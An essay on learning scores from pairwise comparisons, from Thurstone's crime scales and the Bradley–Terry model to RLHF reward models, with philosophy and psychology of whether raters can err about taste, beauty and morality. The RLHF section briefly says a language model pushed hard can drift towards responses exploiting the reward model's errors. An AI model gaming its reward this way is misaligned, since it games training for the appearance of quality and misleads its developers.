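# Learning aesthetic taste and learning moral values from pairwise comparisons

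## How choices between two options become a learned score

Pairwise comparison measures qualities that have no natural unit, such as the taste of a sauce or the seriousness of a crime. A rater sees two options and picks one in answer to a stated question. A statistical model then combines many of these choices and gives each option a score on a common scale. Psychologists developed the method in the 1920s. Food companies, market researchers and sports statisticians adopted it later, and AI developers now use it to train language models on human judgments.

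A person comparing two options may be asked about taste, such as which one they like more, or about morality, such as which act is worse. Other people can challenge a moral answer as mistaken. The same arithmetic turns either kind of answer into a score. This is convenient, but it can make a method with a good record on taste seem equally trustworthy on morality.

### Handwriting and crimes

Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, gave the method its theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that people who compare the same two weights on several occasions give varying answers, at least if the weights are close. He supposed that each object produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer chooses the object whose impression is stronger at that moment. The closer two objects are on the scale, the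 more often their order reverses. The proportion of choices for one object over the other therefore gives the distance between them, in units of the fluctuation. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Thurstone's examples were grey values, cylindrical weights, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. The experimenter first had to specify which attribute the observer would judge. The same equation applied whether that was weight, excellence or any other attribute a specimen can have more or less of.

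Thurstone applied this reasoning to crime in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, a study from the same year. In it, 266 Chicago students compared 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible pairs. They had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, and to guess if the two seemed equal. Thurstone explained the resulting scale with an invented example. If 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B are much further apart on the scale than B and C.

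Of the students, 75.4 per cent thought forgery more serious than bootlegging, and the scale placed every sex offence on the list above every property offence. From the finished scale, Thurstone calculated that 83 per cent of students should judge seduction more serious than forgery, and 82 per cent did. For other pairs, the calculated figure was off by as much as 8 or 9 points. At the top of the scale, rape ranked above homicide because of how the two compared with the other 17 offences, even though 56 per cent of students picked homicide when comparing the two directly. Thurstone thought this might be due merely to unreliability in the data.

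Thurstone's study dealt only with how serious the students judged the crimes to be, and he wrote that their ranking might be "quite wrong" by objective standards. Decades later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he described the move from weights to crimes as a way to make a dull class more interesting. Instead of asking which of two weights was heavier, he asked students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. Although the first question was about the student's own liking and the second was about wrongdoing, he tabulated the answers in the same way and looked for one equation to fit both.

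### The Bradley–Terry model

Most AI work uses a close relative of Thurstone's equation. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score, s, and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend on the difference between their scores:

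P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 for A raises it to about 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to about 88, and a lead of 3 to about 95. A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. A score has no meaning on its own because the formula uses only this difference, so adding 10 to every score leaves the chances unchanged.

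This formula follows if odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. For example, if raters choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. Thurstone's version uses the bell curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic curve, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

Statisticians find the scores by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each choice the raters made. Assuming the choices are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record. The fitted scores are the ones that maximize this likelihood.

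Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, worked through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The calculation starts every version at the same value, then adjusts the values over several rounds, usually about ten, until the model's predicted number of wins for each version matches the actual number. Tasters had preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 per cent, and the fitted model puts the chance at 83 per cent. Nobody had compared version 3 with version 4, but the model still gives version 3 a 62 per cent chance of being preferred, because tasters had compared each of them with versions 1 and 2.

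Such indirect predictions need a connected design, in which a chain of comparisons links every option to every other. Estimating finite scores also requires some disagreement in the choices. If all raters choose A over B every time and nothing else links the two, a larger gap between their scores always fits better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

### Reward models and the training of language models

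A table of scores covers only the options that raters have compared. A language model can produce a practically endless number of answers, so developers replace the table with a function, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that already converts text into a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B) and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. Then they adjust the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns a high probability to the choices that raters made. In the simplest version, this is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists of numbers. Responses with similar lists get similar scores, so the reward model can also score text that no rater has read.

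The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) outlines it, raters rank a language model's outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, train a reward model on the result, and use the reward model to adjust the language model. In this last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model in small steps towards responses with higher scores. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model pushed hard to score well can drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

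A newer technique, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but a response's score is implicit in how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did.

All this assumes that everyone shares the same scores. A user-specific score drops that assumption by giving each rater u a separate score s(u, A) for every option A, and the formula then applies within that rater's choices. Bradley and Terry gave a small example in 1952, which Bradley reprints. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each tasted every pair of diets five times. One taster chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. When Bradley and Terry pooled the choices, the three diets looked much alike and the test found no significant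 difference. Fitting each taster separately put the chance of choosing diet 1 over diet 2 at 10 per cent for one and 64 per cent for the other, so the pooled scores described neither taster.

With thousands of users and only a handful of choices from each, there is too little data to fit a full table for each person. The personalized reward models that Liu and colleagues survey therefore share most of the network among all users and use information about each rater to adjust how the features of a response count.

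### A poem and a lie with the same gap

Suppose 100 raters read two poems, and 73 of them prefer poem A to poem B. With only this pair to fit, the maximum likelihood scores are those for which the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The gap between the scores is therefore the logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99.

Suppose 100 raters read about two lies, and 73 judge lie A worse than lie B. The gap is again the logarithm of 73/27, about 0.99. A higher score now means worse, but this changes only the label on the scale. The two data files would be identical apart from the names of the options. The gap might reflect how much people like something, what they believe about it, or how wrong it is. We could tell which only from the question the raters answered, and the model doesn't include that question.

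More raters would give a more precise estimate of how people choose, but would not remove the effect of false beliefs on their choices. With 100 raters, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 raters and the same proportion choosing lie A, it shrinks to between 0.95 and 1.04. But if many of those who picked lie A wrongly believed that it had caused somebody to lose a job, the estimated gap would still include the effect of that belief.

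The 0.99 measures how reliably people choose A, not how much more beautiful or more wrong A is. Nearly everyone would call stealing $101 worse than stealing $100 in the same circumstances, so the fitted gap between the two scores would be very large, though the moral difference is tiny. Raters might split evenly over two grave but very different crimes, and the fitted gap would then be zero. Thurstone inferred that two things are close if people often confuse them. That inference is safest when the confusion comes from a blur in perception that is about equally large for every pair, which is plausible for lifted weights but much less so for crimes.

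Real datasets mix questions of different kinds. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking the latest sources, and the user preferred that answer. The user may have chosen it because it had the right name, because they liked fuller and more careful answers, or for both reasons, but the choice is used to fit the score in the same way regardless. Coyne argues that developers should decide beforehand what role a rater's choice plays, particularly whether it settles the question or is only evidence about the answer.

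### What comparison data can identify

Most statistical work on the Bradley–Terry model assumes that true scores exist and asks how quickly one can find them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start with the data instead. In their analysis, comparisons give information about the probability that raters prefer one option to another, for each context and each pair they compare. Unlimited data would reveal these probabilities exactly, but that each option has a single score is an additional assumption.

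The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption in giving each option a single score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability, while the model has only n − 1 free scores. For Thurstone's 19 offences, it would have to reproduce 171 proportions with 18 free scores. The model cannot fit a game like rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other.

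Scores can fail to fit the choices even when the majorities form a consistent order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the exact condition for a fit, which is that the logarithms of the odds must sum to zero around any closed loop of options. If 73 per cent of raters choose A over B, and 73 per cent choose B over C, then 88 per cent must choose A over C. If only 60 per cent do, the majorities still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores reproduces all three proportions.

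Developers will generally fit the model without running this test, and the calculation returns scores regardless. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores are the closest approximation the Bradley–Terry formula allows, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. So two teams could get different scores from the same raters by showing them different selections of pairs. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when a true score existed and by 6.6 points when none did.

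The closest approximation can even rank the options in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, about 60 per cent of raters choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 88 per cent choose B over C. Most raters prefer A to each alternative, but if they see each pair equally often, the fitted scores rank B first. This is because B's wide margin over C gives it more wins in total, about 128 in 200 comparisons against 120 for A. Thurstone's result for homicide and rape has the same form, although sampling error alone may explain it.

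How often this matters in practice is less clear. Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. A single score per model could not represent 4.2 per cent of the voting pattern, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This misfit is small, and Xing concedes that pooling different users and prompts could have produced it. Bradley, after long experience with food and consumer tests, likewise reported that the model usually fits well. Where it did not, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Thurstone's data on crimes passed a similar check, so a good fit does not show which kind of question the raters were answering.

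Even where a true score exists, learning it requires pairs with clear differences and comparisons that cover the cases of interest. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same set of general requests. The model trained on comparisons from the same source as the test reached 82.2 per cent accuracy, while two models trained on safety-focused datasets reached 74.0 and 74.8 per cent. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people. The result still fits the theory that comparisons concentrated on one kind of difference leave other kinds poorly measured.

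Another limit is that separating raters' values from their biases takes other information or further assumptions, however many pairs they see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the rater's attention multiplied by the difference the rater would find on full deliberation, plus a default leaning, for example towards the option shown first. A gap of 0.99 could come from a difference of 0.99 at full attention, or from one of 9.9 at a tenth of it. An even split could mean that two options are equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way nobody had time to notice. Xing proves that if the default leanings can take any value, every possible ranking is compatible with the same choices. This may matter little for the two poems, since a quality that a reader never notices may do nothing for that reader's enjoyment. But if lie B did serious harm that the raters overlooked, they may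 have been wrong to call lie A worse.

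## When a rater can be wrong: taste, beauty and morality

A witness who says a car was red is giving evidence about its colour, and the car would still have been red if the witness had said blue. Someone who tastes two soups and prefers the leek is in a different position, because if they had tasted both properly and preferred the tomato, the tomato would have been the soup they liked better.

A rater's answer can therefore be evidence of a fact, or it can determine the fact. The rater has authority over a question if their considered answer determines the matter. Saying that they prefer one soup doesn't cause them to prefer it, but once they have tasted both and thought about them, there is no further standard by which their answer could be mistaken. The answer has to be considered because raters can slip, for example by mixing up the two bowls.

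The same test gives a different result for the two lies in the earlier example. If the raters had called lie B worse, most people would not think that their judgment made it worse. They would want to know whom each lie affected and how.

### Five questions about two letters

Suppose a man has died slowly and in pain, and a friend is writing to his widow. Letter A falsely tells her that he felt nothing. Letter B does not mention pain. A developer could ask a rater to compare the letters in at least five ways.

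| Question | What makes an answer correct | How a sincere rater can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you like? | The rater's own response to the letters | Misreading a letter, or answering too fast |
| Which is more beautiful or better made? | Disputed: the rater's taste, or a standard that good judges share | Inexperience, prejudice, inattention |
| Which fits your values? | What the rater holds important, together with the facts about the letters | Missing the lie in letter A, or not seeing what a principle implies |
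| Which do you believe is right? | What the rater believes | Hardly at all |
| Which is right? | Disputed, but on most theories not the rater's own opinion | False beliefs about the facts, self-interest, bad principles |

One rater could give different answers to these questions. She might like letter A because it is warm, but think B is better written. B also fits her values, because she has always put honesty first, but she now suspects that her strictness about honesty is only a habit from childhood. She believes kindness should take priority in this case, so she calls A the right letter to send, though she could be mistaken about that.

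The rater is the authority on what she likes and what she believes, but only partly on which letter fits her values. She decides how much honesty matters to her, but whether letter A contains a lie depends on how the man died. If she did not know that he had suffered, she might choose A and be wrong by her own values.

People can easily confuse what a rater believes is right with what is right, because a sincere rater must give the same answer to both questions. Nobody can sincerely say "I believe A is right, but B is right." The recorded choices would therefore be the same whichever question the rater was asked, which is another reason to follow Coyne's advice and decide beforehand what role those choices play.

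The difference appears when a rater changes their mind. In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Kölbel gives an example in which he believes on Monday that Matisse is the better painter, and also that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he has changed his mind. He now thinks that Monday's belief about Matisse was false, but it is still true that he preferred Matisse on Monday. Likewise, someone who decides that comforting lies are wrong after all will say that their old moral opinion was false, while agreeing that they held it.

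### Sardines and faultless disagreement

Philosophers often study the difference between taste and fact by looking at disagreement. Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as a situation in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake.

Suppose one diner thinks sardines are tasty and another thinks they are not. Both have eaten sardines many times, and neither seems to be mistaken. If the same two people disagreed about how many people were in the room, they would assume at least one of them had miscounted.

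Kölbel claims only that some disagreements about taste are faultless. In one of his examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, another film actress, but he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. He might see his mistake if he looked at a photograph of her. Kölbel also lists moral value among the subjects on which people might disagree without fault, so the definition does not by itself separate taste from morality.

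A short argument seems to rule out faultless disagreement. If one diner believes sardines are tasty and another believes they are not, one of them believes something untrue, because sardines are either tasty or not. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of the diners is mistaken.

Realists accept this argument and say that one diner is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this does not explain why people would recount the heads in a room to settle a disagreement but would not investigate whether sardines are tasty. Some realists soften the view by saying that both diners formed their opinions properly, though one opinion is false. Kölbel finds this puzzling too, because it is hard to see what would make a diner's opinion about sardines false if the diner had all the relevant evidence and reasoned without error.

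Contextualists say the diners are not contradicting each other. They take "sardines are tasty" to mean something like "sardines are tasty to me", so both diners can be speaking the truth. This explains why neither is at fault, but only by removing the disagreement. It also removes the difference between thinking Matisse is better and preferring him. Kölbel needs that difference to say on Wednesday that one of his Monday beliefs was false and the other true.

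Relativists, including Kölbel, try to show that two diners can disagree without either making a mistake. On their view, one diner affirms exactly what the other denies, but the claim is true by one diner's standard of taste and false by the other's. In Kölbel's version, people make a mistake only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. Someone who gags on every anchovy and insists that anchovies are tasty would still be mistaken.

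This view has difficulties too. In *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Palmira considers Bob, who finds aubergines tasty, and Margaret, who does not. If Margaret judges everyone's beliefs by her own standard of taste, she must count Bob's belief that aubergines are tasty as false. If believing something false is a fault, she must also say that Bob is at fault. Bob, judging by his own standard, must say the same of her, so the disagreement no longer looks faultless to either of them.

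In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) objects that relativists count too many disagreements as faultless. Two people who disagree about whether Mozart was a better composer than Beethoven may both be faultless. It is much harder to say this of someone who thinks the nursery rhyme *Three Blind Mice* is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Yet that person may be reporting their own standard of taste accurately, which is all that simple relativism requires. Baker's alternative relies on the verdicts of ideal critics and allows that some comparisons between works are neither true nor false.

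None of this matters much when raters are only asked which food they like. "I like sardines" and "I don't" are consistent when different people say them, so realists, contextualists and relativists can all accept both answers. They disagree about how to understand the claims that sardines are tasty or that one symphony is better than another.

### The key in the wine

Judgments of beauty do not fit a simple contrast between taste and fact, because people treat some of them as mistaken. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Hume begins with the view that nobody can be wrong about beauty, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. A thousand different feelings about the same object are then all right, whereas only one of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact can be true. Hume then points out that people do not apply this view consistently. Anyone who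 ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as the mountain on Tenerife.

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how some people can be better judges than others of something that rests on feeling. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them. Then somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume thinks that poems, too, have qualities that naturally please or displease, and that an insensitive or inexperienced reader can miss them, although he does not think beauty itself is in a poem the way the key was in the barrel.

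Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, people with sound sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works, and put aside their prejudices. He thinks judges need practice because a first reading is often hurried and confused, and comparison because people who know only crude paintings will admire them. A rater who sees two poems side by side has compared only two, while Hume wanted judges who knew the best work of many periods and nations.

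Hume leaves some differences in taste to the individual. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between these preferences.

Hume is less tolerant about morals. He thinks readers should make allowances for princesses who carry water and other harmless old customs, but he sees a real flaw in a poem that describes vicious conduct without condemning it. He also warns that agreement on moral words can hide disagreement about conduct. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise virtue, but Homer's Ulysses lies constantly, while Fénelon has Ulysses's son risk his life rather than lie. Similarly, two raters who both say they value honesty might choose different letters to the widow.

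Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, separates liking from beauty more sharply. A man who calls Canary wine agreeable won't mind if someone corrects him to "agreeable to me", but Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to call a building or a poem "beautiful for me". A person who calls something beautiful demands that others agree, even if experience suggests that many won't. No rule or proof can compel them to agree, and people insist on looking for themselves.

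Kant still thinks a judgment of beauty can be mistaken. People sometimes think they are judging an object's beauty when part of their pleasure comes from its private appeal to them. In Kant's view, a person making a moral judgment also demands everyone's agreement, but moral judgments rest on concepts, so the person can give reasons for them.

If Hume or Kant is right, raters have less authority when a developer asks "which poem is better?" than when the developer asks "which poem do you like?" A reader can be right that a poem bored them and still be wrong to call it the worse poem. Questions about workmanship often also involve plain facts, such as whether a summary leaves out the main finding of the article it summarizes.

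### Moral error without moral realism

Moral realists have the simplest account of how a rater can be wrong about ethics. *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (Pölzler, 2016) defines moral realism as the view that some moral claims are true, independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, a rater who judges the less bad of two lies to be the worse one has a false belief, like someone who gets a date wrong.

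Realists quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cite self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination, too little systematic reflection and ignorance of ordinary facts as causes of such errors. For example, two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they have different beliefs about its effects.

People who reject moral realism can also say that a rater has made a moral mistake. Cultural relativists, as Pölzler defines them, hold that an act is wrong if and only if the culture in which someone judges it predominantly judges it wrong. On this view, a rater can be mistaken because they misjudge what their own culture condemns or fail to see that a new case falls under an accepted rule. Awkwardly, the view also implies that a lone critic of a custom everyone else accepts is mistaken.

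Other relativists think that calling an act right means, roughly, that the speaker's own standards permit it. A rater can then be wrong by misunderstanding the act or misapplying those standards, and someone who shares the standards can point out the mistake. Response-dependence theorists instead tie rightness to how people would respond under suitable conditions, or to what an ideal observer would approve of. On their view, a tired or misinformed rater may be wrong because their response differs from the one that sets the standard.

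Expressivists start further from realism, holding that moral statements express attitudes and do not describe facts. In an example that Pölzler quotes, A. J. Ayer compared saying that stealing money is wrong to saying "Stealing money: Boo!" On Ayer's view, people cannot strictly dispute about values. When they seem to, they are arguing about a related fact, and one of them can be wrong about that fact. For example, a rater who condemns lie A because it supposedly made somebody lose a job would be mistaken if the lie had no such effect.

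Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, think that moral judgments can contradict and follow from one another, much as ordinary beliefs do. Kölbel argues that such expressivists should also accept that it is a mistake to judge that something is so when it is not. An expressivist who thinks that cruelty is wrong can therefore say that someone who approves of it is mistaken. In saying this, the expressivist takes a moral stand against cruelty, but so does a realist who says the same.

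Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe objective moral facts, that no such facts exist, and that all moral claims are therefore false. So they think every rater who calls one lie morally worse than another is wrong. They would not conclude from the absence of moral facts that the rater's opinion settles the question.

The contrast between taste and morality disappears only under thoroughgoing subjectivism. Pölzler defines individual subjectivism as the view that an act is wrong if and only if the person judging it believes it is wrong. On this view, every sincere moral judgment is true, and a rater has the same authority over right and wrong as over the taste of soup. Even if a rater condemned the lie because they mistakenly thought someone had lost a job because of it, their judgment would be true for as long as they believed the lie was wrong.

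Few philosophers accept this, and Pölzler calls it obviously implausible. A related and equally simple view is that moral statements only report the speaker's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection, which goes back to G. E. Moore. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says that it is permissible, they seem to disagree. But if Jane is only reporting that she disapproves of it, and Eric is only reporting that he doesn't, both reports can be true and the two of them are not disagreeing.

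### What ordinary people think

Philosophers often appeal to how people ordinarily think about these matters, and psychologists have tested how people do think about them. For *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), Goodwin and Darley gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), ethics (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad), social conventions (it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar) and taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement, and whether it was true, false or an opinion.

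The experimenters then chose five statements on which each student had a strong view, two of them ethical, and told the student that another participant disagreed. Students could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, that they might be mistaken themselves, or something else. Goodwin and Darley combined the two sets of answers into a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they called a statement true or false and thought that someone was mistaken, 1 if they called it an opinion and thought that neither side had to be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed.

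Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, social conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In a second experiment, Goodwin and Darley asked 76 people whether there could be a correct answer, instead of having them choose between "true", "false" and "opinion". The averages, in the same order, were 2.70, 2.60, 1.97 and 1.43. In both experiments people treated their ethical views much more like facts than like tastes. Strong feeling does not explain this, because they also agreed strongly with many of the statements about taste.

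But the students did not treat all ethical statements alike. In the first experiment, 61 per cent called the statement about the bank robbery true. Only 8 per cent called a statement permitting assisted dying true, and 2 per cent a statement permitting abortion, although on average the students mildly agreed with both. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight ethical statements in the same category. The question about disagreement covered only views that a student held strongly, so it probably gave extra weight to uncontroversial cases such as robbery.

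Pölzler argues that these experiments do not show that people are moral realists. Someone can call a moral statement true and still think that a culture's attitudes make it true. The other participant was apparently a student at the same university, so a cultural relativist could have concluded that one of the two was mistaken. In the first stages of the two experiments, over half of all the answers about ethical statements were "opinion" or "no correct answer". Pölzler concludes that most people are realists about some moral issues and not about others.

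This is a good objection to the claim about realism, but a weaker one to the contrast with taste. In about 70 per cent of their answers about ethical disagreements, participants thought that one side must be mistaken, so they believed that a sincere moral answer can be wrong, whatever would make it wrong. The variation between issues is a bigger problem, since it suggests that many people think of their views on abortion more as they think of their taste in singers. The sample was also narrow, since nearly all of the 126 people in the two experiments were Princeton undergraduates.

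The evidence on beauty is much broader. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful, then to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7 per cent said that one of the two people was correct and the other was not. 41 per cent said both were correct, and 52 per cent said neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness in this case.

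The least popular answer in every region was that only one of the two people was correct. The share who chose it ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. The regions differed more over the other answers. In East Asia 54 per cent said that both were correct, while in South America 69 per cent said that neither was.

Cova and colleagues checked whether their wording had produced this result. In a follow-up with 214 Americans, some people imagined a disagreement about whether a painting was beautiful, and others a disagreement about whether a distant tower was round. In the tower case, 70 per cent said that one person was correct and the other was not, compared with 13 per cent in the painting case. The 30 per cent who did not give this answer about the tower are a large share for a question about shape. Asking about truth instead of correctness made little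 difference.

The researchers also noticed that "I find this painting very beautiful" sounds like a report about the speaker. When they changed it to "This painting is beautiful", the share who thought only one side was correct rose to 23 per cent. They concede that their main study may have overstated the rejection of a common standard by about 10 percentage points. Even so, the large majority did not make the demand that Kant thought everyone makes.

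Contesi, Terrone and colleagues accept these figures in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, but think they don't affect Hume's puzzle. The puzzle is that people say there is no correct answer about beauty, yet argue about films, defer to critics and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Contesi and colleagues compare this to employers who sincerely reject racism but pass over job applicants with black-sounding names, which a questionnaire about explicit beliefs would miss. They add that people often use "beautiful" just to express pleasure, as in "I had a beautiful day."

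Cova and colleagues suggest that people may argue about art to win others over to their own attitude, and may admire good taste because of what it reveals about a person's character or intelligence. These motives would explain the arguments even if people don't implicitly believe in correct answers. The surveys by Cova and colleagues can't show whether this explanation or the one Contesi and colleagues prefer is right, because they recorded what people say about disputes, not how people conduct them. The safest assumption for a developer is that when raters choose the more beautiful of two poems, some are reporting which one they like more and others are trying to say which one is better.

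### Coffee, a false attribution and cruelty

A fifteen-year-old tries coffee and prefers cocoa. Ten years later the same person prefers coffee. Their first answer was not wrong, because at fifteen they did like cocoa better. It would be wrong only as a prediction, if they had said that they would never come to like coffee. (People also give different answers for no good reason, which is a separate problem.)

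Asking which of two coffees is better is a different question. Hume thought that beginners' impressions are confused and become more exact with practice, so he would not rely on a fifteen-year-old's verdict. He also noticed that a showy style pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. A developer can take users' word for what they like now, but has to predict what they would enjoy after more experience, and both the developer and the users can be wrong about that.

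Next, suppose a buyer chooses one landscape over another because a dealer has said that it is by a famous painter, when in fact an unknown copyist painted it. The buyer's pleasure was real, and if it came from the colours, learning the truth may change nothing. But if it came from the thought of the famous painter working on that very canvas, the buyer may lose interest and will probably say that the choice was a mistake. The buyer is then in much the same position as Kölbel's Bob, who had forgotten one of the two faces he was comparing.

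So people can be wrong even about what they like, if they are mistaken about what is in front of them. The buyer's mistake is easy to correct by saying who painted the picture and asking again, and the new answer settles the matter. Nobody else can insist that the buyer ought to keep liking the picture or stop. The question of which landscape is more beautiful is different. Hume said that a critic should consider nothing but the work itself, and by that rule the famous name should never have influenced the verdict.

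Suppose a rater reads two accounts of how guards treated a prisoner. In one they left him alone, and in the other they tormented him for fun. The rater understands what happened, takes plenty of time, and sincerely says that the guards who tormented him did the better thing. That answer establishes what the rater believes and is good evidence of the rater's values.

The rater's judgment does not settle which guards acted better. A realist will say the rater is mistaken, and an expressivist who opposes cruelty can say the same. A cultural relativist will say so only if the rater's culture condemns such cruelty. An individual subjectivist has to say the rater's judgment is true. The subjectivist may also sincerely condemn the guards, but that judgment would be no truer than the rater's. Most people would take this as a reason to reject subjectivism.

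The buyer had a false belief that someone could correct, but the rater who approves of cruelty may not have one. This rater might give the same answer after learning more about the prisoner, and it is uncertain whether longer reflection would change it. An AI system meant to fit this rater's personal values would have to favour the guards' cruelty, but a system meant to learn what is right would fail if it did so.

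## Whether people give the same answer twice

The rater who approved of the guards' cruelty answered sincerely, even if that judgment of the guards was wrong. Raters can also give answers that do not reflect their own views because they slip, are tired, or have no preference but must choose.

A recorded answer can be wrong about taste as well as ethics, because the developer receives only the rater's click, and a rater can click the option they like less.

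The simplest check is to ask the same question again. If the answers differ, the rater may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or never had a view. Matching answers probably reflect something lasting about the rater, but they can still be wrong, since a rater might consistently favour cruelty.

### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions up to ten times in two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients, and participants chose which should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in how long they would live with the transplant, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink, and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study used five features, including time on the waiting list and obesity.

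Each session contained 60 pairs, and the same six appeared in every session. The researchers changed which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

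A participant who chose patient A eight times out of ten had a stability of 80 per cent, and the two choices of patient B were reversals. Stability cannot fall below 50 per cent, because it counts whichever answer the person gave more often.

When almost everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, at most 1 per cent of answers were reversals. For controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues put the average at about 10 to 18 per cent. The rate was 10 per cent for the only pair that really divided participants in the first study, and 12 to 14 per cent for the three controversial pairs in the second. Some people never changed their answer to a controversial pair, while others chose each patient equally often. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs.

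Carelessness does not seem to explain most of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual one. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, while the usual answer took 9.1 seconds.

A better explanation is that the decisions were close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were. On controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two patients were closer by this measure.

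Some participants may have been indifferent. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their mind. Each click then records a preference the person does not have. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients themselves would care which one was chosen.

The researchers also checked whether people's general way of deciding shifted between sessions. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time on average. For simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, agreement was only about 88 per cent, because 60 answers do not reveal a rule exactly. People's own inconsistency therefore accounts for roughly 7 to 9 percentage points of the disagreement. The samples were small and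 mostly American, and the kidney allocations were hypothetical.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants gave a different answer from their usual one about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. This happened more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

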